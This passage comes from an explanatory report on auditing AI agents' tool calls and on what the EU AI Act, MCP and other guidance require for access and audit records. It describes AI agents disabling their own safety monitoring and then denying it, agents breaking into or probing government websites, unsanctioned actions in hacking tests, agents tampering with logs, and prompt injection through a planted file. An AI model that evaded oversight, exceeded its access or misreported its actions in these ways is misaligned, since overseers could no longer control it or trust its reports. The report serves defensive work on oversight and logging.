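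Discovery delays can also be a misleading measure of how well a company monitors its agents. An incident that nobody discovers has no recorded delay, so a company that rarely looks may appear to do well. If it starts looking properly, it will find old incidents, and its average delay will rise even though its auditing has improved. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI rated two newly disclosed incidents "critical" but had not discovered or disclosed them until months afterwards. It would be unfair to count those delays against the review that ended them. A company could get a better measure by planting harmless but improper tool calls at random times and recording how long its staff take to report them.

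Checking calls before they run can remove the delay. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, an automatic check that the company was using by the end of August 2026. It looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. If it flags a call, it blocks the call, ends the task and alerts a person. This combines visibility with access control, but only for the behaviour the classifier is designed to recognise. It might not catch an agent that is allowed to use the internet and fills in the wrong form.

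### Keeping logs out of the agent's reach

An audit log is much less useful if the agent can alter it. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents running on its models had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one had then denied it. An agent's own account of what it did therefore can't replace an independent record.

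An agent could damage its log without intending to hide anything. If a user asks it to free up disk space, old log files are an obvious thing to delete. An attacker who has taken control of the agent through prompt injection has a stronger reason to delete them.

The log is safest if the software that relays tool calls writes it, using an account that the agent cannot use and preferably a separate computer. That software should be able to add entries but not change old ones. It can also include a cryptographic hash of the previous entry in each new one, so that anyone who checks the log can tell if an earlier entry has changed. The agent may still be allowed to read the log.

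Many coding agents make this difficult because they run commands under the user's account. If the application stores its log in the user's files, the agent can probably edit the log with an ordinary command. The planted file in the Downloads folder exploited the same weakness, since the agent could also edit its own configuration.

An agent might stop the logging instead of altering the log. To guard against this, the software could refuse any call it cannot record. The office assistant could not then email Dana while the log was down. A company could reduce this inconvenience by applying the rule only to calls that send or change something, though a search can also expose private data.

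Tool providers' records offer another safeguard. If an agent erased its deployer's record of the email to Dana, the email provider would normally still have its own. Comparing the two sets of logs would reveal the missing entry if both identified the agent and the call in the same way. Companies with a legal duty to keep logs have a further reason to protect them, but none of these measures ensures that anybody reads the logs.

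### Frequency and prevention

Individual cases cannot show how often such events happen, and the few available rates vary enormously. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) concerns tests in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts found four serious incidents, or about one in 120 million.

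Neither figure is a good estimate for an office assistant. The institute's tests involved hacking, with internet access switched on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards switched off. In the larger search, only about 2% of the transcripts showed any sign of internet access, so most of those runs probably gave Claude no opportunity to enter an outside system. A useful estimate would be based on how often agents with similar tools and work made improper calls.

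Published cases also come disproportionately from AI companies, which keep large numbers of transcripts and have recently begun searching them. A small firm that stores only the names of its assistant's tool calls may have incidents it never discovers. The concentration of cases in AI companies' own tests is therefore weak evidence that ordinary deployments are safer.

Even outside investigators may be unable to count these incidents reliably. Huamani and Burke (2026), in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, report that the research lab Transluce used data on the open web to find further agent activity on government websites. In one case, agents that appeared to come from OpenAI tried and failed to hack a Department of Education site. Transluce could not clearly attribute some of the other activity to the company. The known cases also vary in seriousness. OpenAI disclosed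 that week that its agents had read public information on Securities and Exchange Commission and Census Bureau sites, and the company found no sign that they had accessed accounts or changed anything.

It is also hard to tell what a different design would have prevented. The inbox case is the easiest to judge. The researcher was watching and objected, so would presumably have refused if the application had asked for approval before each deletion. The Medicare case is less clear. The agent had already failed to get data from one agency before it tried Medicare, so if the Medicare website had been blocked, the agent might have tried a third agency. Cutting off its internet access would have prevented the breach, but might also have made the research task impossible.

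To find out which limits work, researchers would need to run the same task many times, changing one limit at a time. Kearns's tests of the medical application came closer to this than any incident report can, although that redesign changed several things at once. AI companies could run better tests of their own incidents, since they have the original transcripts. They could rebuild the website in an isolated environment, give the agent the same task, and see whether it still submits the form when its tool can only read pages.

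## What standards and laws require of access and audit records

The rules that deal directly with agents' tools are mostly advice, and the main binding law, the EU AI Act, contains little about them. A company therefore has to combine several documents to work out what it must log and what it must show its users.

### "Must" and "should" in MCP

In the MCP specification, as in internet standards, a capitalised MUST is an absolute requirement, and a capitalised SHOULD is a recommendation that a developer may depart from for a good reason.

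The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) uses SHOULD, which marks a recommendation, for almost all of its provisions on users' control over tools. It specifies that "there SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny calls, and that applications SHOULD provide a screen that "makes clear which tools are being exposed to the AI model". It also recommends permission prompts, the display of inputs and audit logs, but requires no particular form of user interaction. An application that hid its tools and never asked for approval would ignore several recommendations but could apparently still comply with this part of MCP.

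Most of the MCP specification's mandatory security requirements apply to servers. A server MUST check its inputs, limit how often clients can call its tools, clean up its outputs and "implement proper access controls". The specification does not define "proper", and authorization is optional, so server developers have a lot of freedom in how they control access. Clients MUST treat a provider's labels for a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. When Codex skips its prompt for a tool labelled harmless, it seems to follow this rule only if somebody has good reason to trust the tool's provider.

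MCP's general principles have used stronger language. A January 2025 copy, in *MCP What are Security and Trust & Safety principles in specification?* (2025), includes the sentence "Users must explicitly consent to and understand all data access and operations". Because the "must" is in lower case, it is not a formal requirement under the convention. MCP is also a voluntary standard, and developers are not fined for ignoring it. A company that wants its suppliers to follow the recommendations would have to write them into its contracts.

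### Which agents the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model are broad enough to cover them. Agents must therefore follow the same rules as other AI. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary", so its guidance may change. The amended Act mentions "Agentic AI" once, in a list of codes for the organisations that assess AI products.

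The duties on logs and human oversight apply only to high-risk systems. These are mainly AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices (Annex I), and AI for certain sensitive purposes, such as selecting job applicants (Annex III). An office assistant that reschedules meetings is probably not high-risk, but it could become so if the company also used it to screen applicants or evaluate employees' performance.

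The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed these duties. The duties for systems listed in Annex III had been due to start in August 2026.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules for AI that deals with people or generates content |
| 2 December 2027 | Logging and oversight duties for high-risk systems under Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for high-risk systems under Annex I |
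| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

As of December 2026, the Act's logging duties do not yet bind anyone. The transparency rules already apply, but they concern whether people know they are dealing with AI or AI-generated content. They don't entitle users to a list of an agent's tools.

Other high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start will be exempt until their design changes significantly. Developers often give agents new models and tools, so agents may not stay exempt for long. It is unclear whether adding one tool would count as a significant change.

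### Who has to keep the logs

In the AI Act, a "provider" is the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. This is different from a tool provider. A "deployer" is a person or organisation that uses the system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. If an employer bought its AI assistant from a software firm, the firm would be the provider and the employer would be the deployer. Someone who runs an agent at home to manage their own email would not have a deployer's duties.

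*Article 12*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires providers to design high-risk systems that can automatically record events throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks, support the provider's monitoring after sale and let the deployer monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise people from their faces. These logs must include when each use started and ended, and who verified the result. For other high-risk agents, the provider has to work out what degree of traceability is appropriate. The article doesn't mention tool calls, but it would be hard to trace what an agent did without recording them.

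Providers must also build in "appropriate human-machine interface tools" so that people can oversee the system effectively while it is in use, according to the text of the law on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page. The summary on the European Commission's *Article 14* page says the people overseeing the system must be able to monitor, interpret and override it, and be aware that they may rely on it too much. Oversight measures should be proportionate to the system's risks and autonomy. A permission prompt for every call would be one such measure, but the Act doesn't require it. Given how many dangerous commands Anthropic's testers approved, a provider that relied on prompts alone might struggle to show that its oversight was effective.

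The deployer has to make the oversight happen. Its main duties, set out on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, are to:

- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- monitor the system, suspend its use if it may present a risk, and report serious incidents
- keep the automatic logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise
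- inform workers and their representatives before using the system in the workplace.

The person who oversees an agent does not have to be someone who uses it. A company could comply by having a compliance officer watch a recruitment agent, without ever showing the logs to the recruiters who work with it. Article 26 gives those recruiters no right to see the logs, although the company would have to tell job applicants that it was using a high-risk system to help make decisions about them.

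The words "under its control" matter because a rented agent's logs may be on the software firm's servers. Article 19 gives providers a similar duty to keep the logs they control. A tool provider's records fall outside both duties if neither company controls them. The Act partly fills this gap by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with anyone who supplies tools for it. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The 2026 amendments added fines for breaching this duty. The duty does not apply to tools that are publicly available under a free and open-source licence, as many MCP servers are.

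The Commission's AI Office will supervise the provider of most agents whose developer also makes the underlying model. The office can order a company to give it access to a system and to keep the data and documents needed to check compliance. Such an order would presumably come too late to preserve logs that the developer had already deleted.

### Standards for AI logs

Technical standards should eventually give providers more detail on what to log. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), a draft from European and international standards bodies, defines common requirements for recording events in AI systems and a model for organising the information, and also covers security and privacy. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported in June that this standard had reached its final draft, while a related European one, prEN 18229-1, had only reached public comment.

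Until the standards are ready, companies have to rely on guidance. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a guide to the Act's record-keeping rules, but it is not legally binding, and AESIA planned to revise it once the EU had adopted the amendments. A company designing its logs now should probably record calls in a form it can convert later, since changing the format is easier than recovering details it never saved.

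### Guidance in Australia and Singapore

Australia's government standard on agentic AI deals with tools much more directly than the AI Act. Under statement AGT.7, government agencies "should" select tools that let AI agents interact with their environment. This "may include" giving an agent only the tools it needs, with clear permissions and limits on what it can execute. It may also include audit logs that track activity across agents and tools, covering external data retrieval, code execution, calls to external services and human oversight.

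Logging human oversight is useful because it would record approvals as well as calls. But an agency can treat all of this as optional, and AGT.7 doesn't specify which details to log, how long to keep them or who may read them. It also covers only agents that agencies use themselves, so it would not have applied to the OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare statistics website.

Voluntary guidelines from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, encourage chatbot deployers to publish a "chatbot info card", a single page of essential information for users. The card should cover what the chatbot can and can't do, how safe and reliable it is, how it handles users' data and how to report problems. Deployers should link to it when someone first uses the chatbot and keep it up to date. One concrete statement in each of the four areas is enough to meet the suggested minimum.

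This minimum doesn't include a list of the agent's tools, which could be useful on an info card. IMDA acknowledges that agentic assistants may not fit neatly into its categories, and advises deployers to consider whether a chatbot takes actions for its user. The guidelines also exclude chatbots that only a company's own staff use, so the office assistant would fall outside them. Even a good card describes an agent only in general, so a user couldn't learn from it that the agent had just written to Dana.

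### Salesforce's terms for outside agents

Tool providers can set binding rules without waiting for a law. Salesforce (2026), whose software many companies use to store customer records, has mandatory terms for third-party agents that call its APIs. Developers must not mask the identity of the calling application or use a chain of agents to hide which one started the call. Agents must follow least privilege in the data they access and keep. They should also use credentials assigned specifically to them.

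If the office assistant's customer database ran on Salesforce, the simplest way to satisfy the ban on AI-only tools would be to let the assistant log in as the employee using it. But Salesforce's log might then show that the employee opened Dana's record, even though the assistant did. It would be better to give the assistant its own identity and limit it to what the employee is allowed to do. Salesforce's terms require an agent's application to identify itself honestly, but they don't require the agent to name the person it is working for.

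Salesforce also recommends that agents use its agent-specific interfaces, such as MCP, where available, instead of its general APIs. The recommendation doesn't require AI-only tools.

Contract terms like these can apply to agents that no AI law covers, but they bind only those who accept them and mainly protect the tool provider. Salesforce, for example, has an interest in knowing which agents use its systems but less reason to make sure that an agent's user can read the log.

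### A sample audit record

None of these documents gives a complete list of fields for recording an ordinary tool call. The record below combines their requirements with details that would have helped in the incidents and experiments. It covers the office assistant's email to Dana and assumes the assistant asked its user for approval.

| Field | Sample entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| User | Employee 2291 | For whom did the agent act? |
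| Agent | Office assistant 4.2, with the name and version of its model | Which software made the call? |
| Tool and definition version | "send_email" on the company's mail server; definition fingerprint 7c1e… | Which description of the tool did the model receive? |
| Inputs | Dana's address; a message proposing 9 December at 10:00 "because I have a hospital appointment" | What did the agent send, and to whom? |
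| Authority used | Employee 2291's email token, which permits sending only | Whose permission made the call possible? |
| Approval | Employee 2291 clicked "allow" at 14:02:09; the prompt showed only the recipient and subject | Who decided, and what could they see? |
| Result | The mail server accepted message 58813 | Did the operation succeed? |
| Time | 30 November 2026, 14:02:11 UTC | When did it happen, and in what order? |

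Audit logs need separate fields for the user and the agent, so that reviewers can see which employee made a request and don't mistake the agent's errors for the employee's. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) specifies that clients SHOULD identify themselves on every request. A dishonest client could give a false name, so logging software should take identities from the access token where it can.

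The definition needs a fingerprint because MCP's tool definitions have no version number. The July 2026 revision also lets a client reuse a server's list of tools for a period the server suggests, so the model may receive an older definition than the server currently offers. The company could store the full text of each definition once and put only its fingerprint in each record. It should do this for every definition the model received, including those of tools the agent never called, in case one was poisoned.

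The authority field would expose a confused deputy. If the assistant had looked up Dana's address with its own database login, the entry for that call would show that it had not used the employee's permissions. An investigator could then check whether the employee should have had access to the address.

The approval entry shows that the hospital detail got through because the prompt left out the message itself. If a standing rule or an automatic reviewer had allowed the call, the entry should have identified the rule or reviewer and its version. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, takes a similar view of human oversight under the AI Act. It counts a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide and the event that triggers an intervention as evidence of oversight, but not an organisational chart.

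The Model Context Protocol's extension for interactive panels lets a user start a call by clicking a button that a server has supplied. The action goes through the same audit and consent path as a direct tool call. This helps keep the audit record complete, but the record then has to show whether the user or the model made the choice.

Results are easy to record wrongly. When an MCP tool fails, for example because a date is invalid, the server usually returns an ordinary result with an error flag inside it. A log that recorded only that the server replied would show a failed email as sent. Even a correct entry shows only that the mail server accepted the message, not that Dana read it.

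Timestamps show the order of the calls, but they can't reliably show which five made up the task, especially if the assistant was working for several people at once. MCP's standard trace labels would connect the five calls, and the record of the calendar search would then show where the hospital appointment came from. The July 2026 revision deprecates MCP's built-in logging and suggests general tools such as OpenTelemetry instead, so a deployer has to set up this kind of log itself.

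### Full logs and privacy

The sample record would help the company investigate the leak, but it reveals the leaked hospital appointment to anyone who can read the log, perhaps including the employee's manager. The record also shows when the employee was working and how quickly they clicked "allow". Chan and colleagues warned about this problem in their proposal for activity logs, and it becomes more serious as logs become more complete.

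In the EU, the AI Act leaves the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in force. The GDPR requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and keep it no longer than necessary. A hospital appointment probably counts as health data, which the GDPR gives extra protection. People can also request the personal data a company holds about them, so Dana might be entitled to see log entries that concern her.

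The two laws conflict less than they seem to. datenschutz notizen, a German website on data protection, treats the six-month minimum for high-risk systems as a "legal baseline" for deciding how long to keep logs. But data protection law can override that duty, which covers the logs a system generates and doesn't require them to include the full text of every email. For an office assistant that isn't high-risk, the Act sets no minimum, so the company needs another justification for what it keeps.

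Redaction removes sensitive details before they enter the log. The company could replace the text of the email with a fingerprint and a note that the message drew on calendar data. If Dana later produced the email, the company could use the fingerprint to confirm that it was genuine, but it couldn't discover the leak from the log alone. Fingerprints also protect short inputs such as phone numbers poorly, because someone could compute the fingerprint of every possible number and look for a match. Software that removes only the sensitive words would keep more of the evidence, but would sometimes miss details such as "I'm seeing Dr Patel at 9:30", which reveals much the same thing without mentioning a hospital.

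Deleting logs after a fixed period limits how much can leak, but some incidents take a long time to find. Anthropic discovered one intrusion about seven months after it happened, by which time logs kept for only six months would have been deleted. A reasonable compromise is to delete the text of messages and results after a few weeks and keep the other fields for a year or more. Both periods could be longer for tools that can do serious harm.

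When a log uses a chain of hashes to protect against tampering, deleting a sentence from an old entry makes the log look altered. A company can avoid this by storing the sensitive text separately and putting only its hash in the log. It can then delete the text without breaking the chain.

Restricted access keeps the details but limits who can read them. Most administrators could see only that the assistant had sent an email at 14:02, and would need a stated reason and a second person's approval to open the text. The system should also log each time someone opens it. The employee using the assistant is a sensible exception to these limits, since they already know about the appointment and are the person most likely to notice that the email shouldn't have mentioned it. Their copy might still need some redaction, because the record of the database lookup would contain Dana's overdue invoices.

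Restricting access to the records seems the best choice for emails and other calls that are hard to undo, because it preserves the evidence. For routine searches, a company could redact more and delete sooner. It would lose some ability to investigate, but most searches will never need investigating.

### Whether users must be able to operate the tools

None of these rules requires that users be able to perform an agent's operations themselves. MCP's recommendations cover seeing tools and refusing calls. Australia's standard covers which tools an agent gets, Singapore's guidelines cover what users know, and Salesforce's terms cover how agents identify themselves. A company could follow all of them and still give its assistant access to a customer database that no employee can open.

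The AI Act comes closest to requiring that people be able to do whatever their AI agent can do, because under it people must be able to override a high-risk system. If a recruitment agent wrongly rejects an applicant and updates a database that only it can change, an overseer who can't correct the entry has not really overridden the decision. The provider or deployer would have to give people some way to correct it, even if only by asking an administrator. But this argument supports access for the overseer, not necessarily the user, and it applies better to changing data than to searching it. The override requirement will also have no legal force until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, employers that want this access for their staff will have to adopt the rule themselves.
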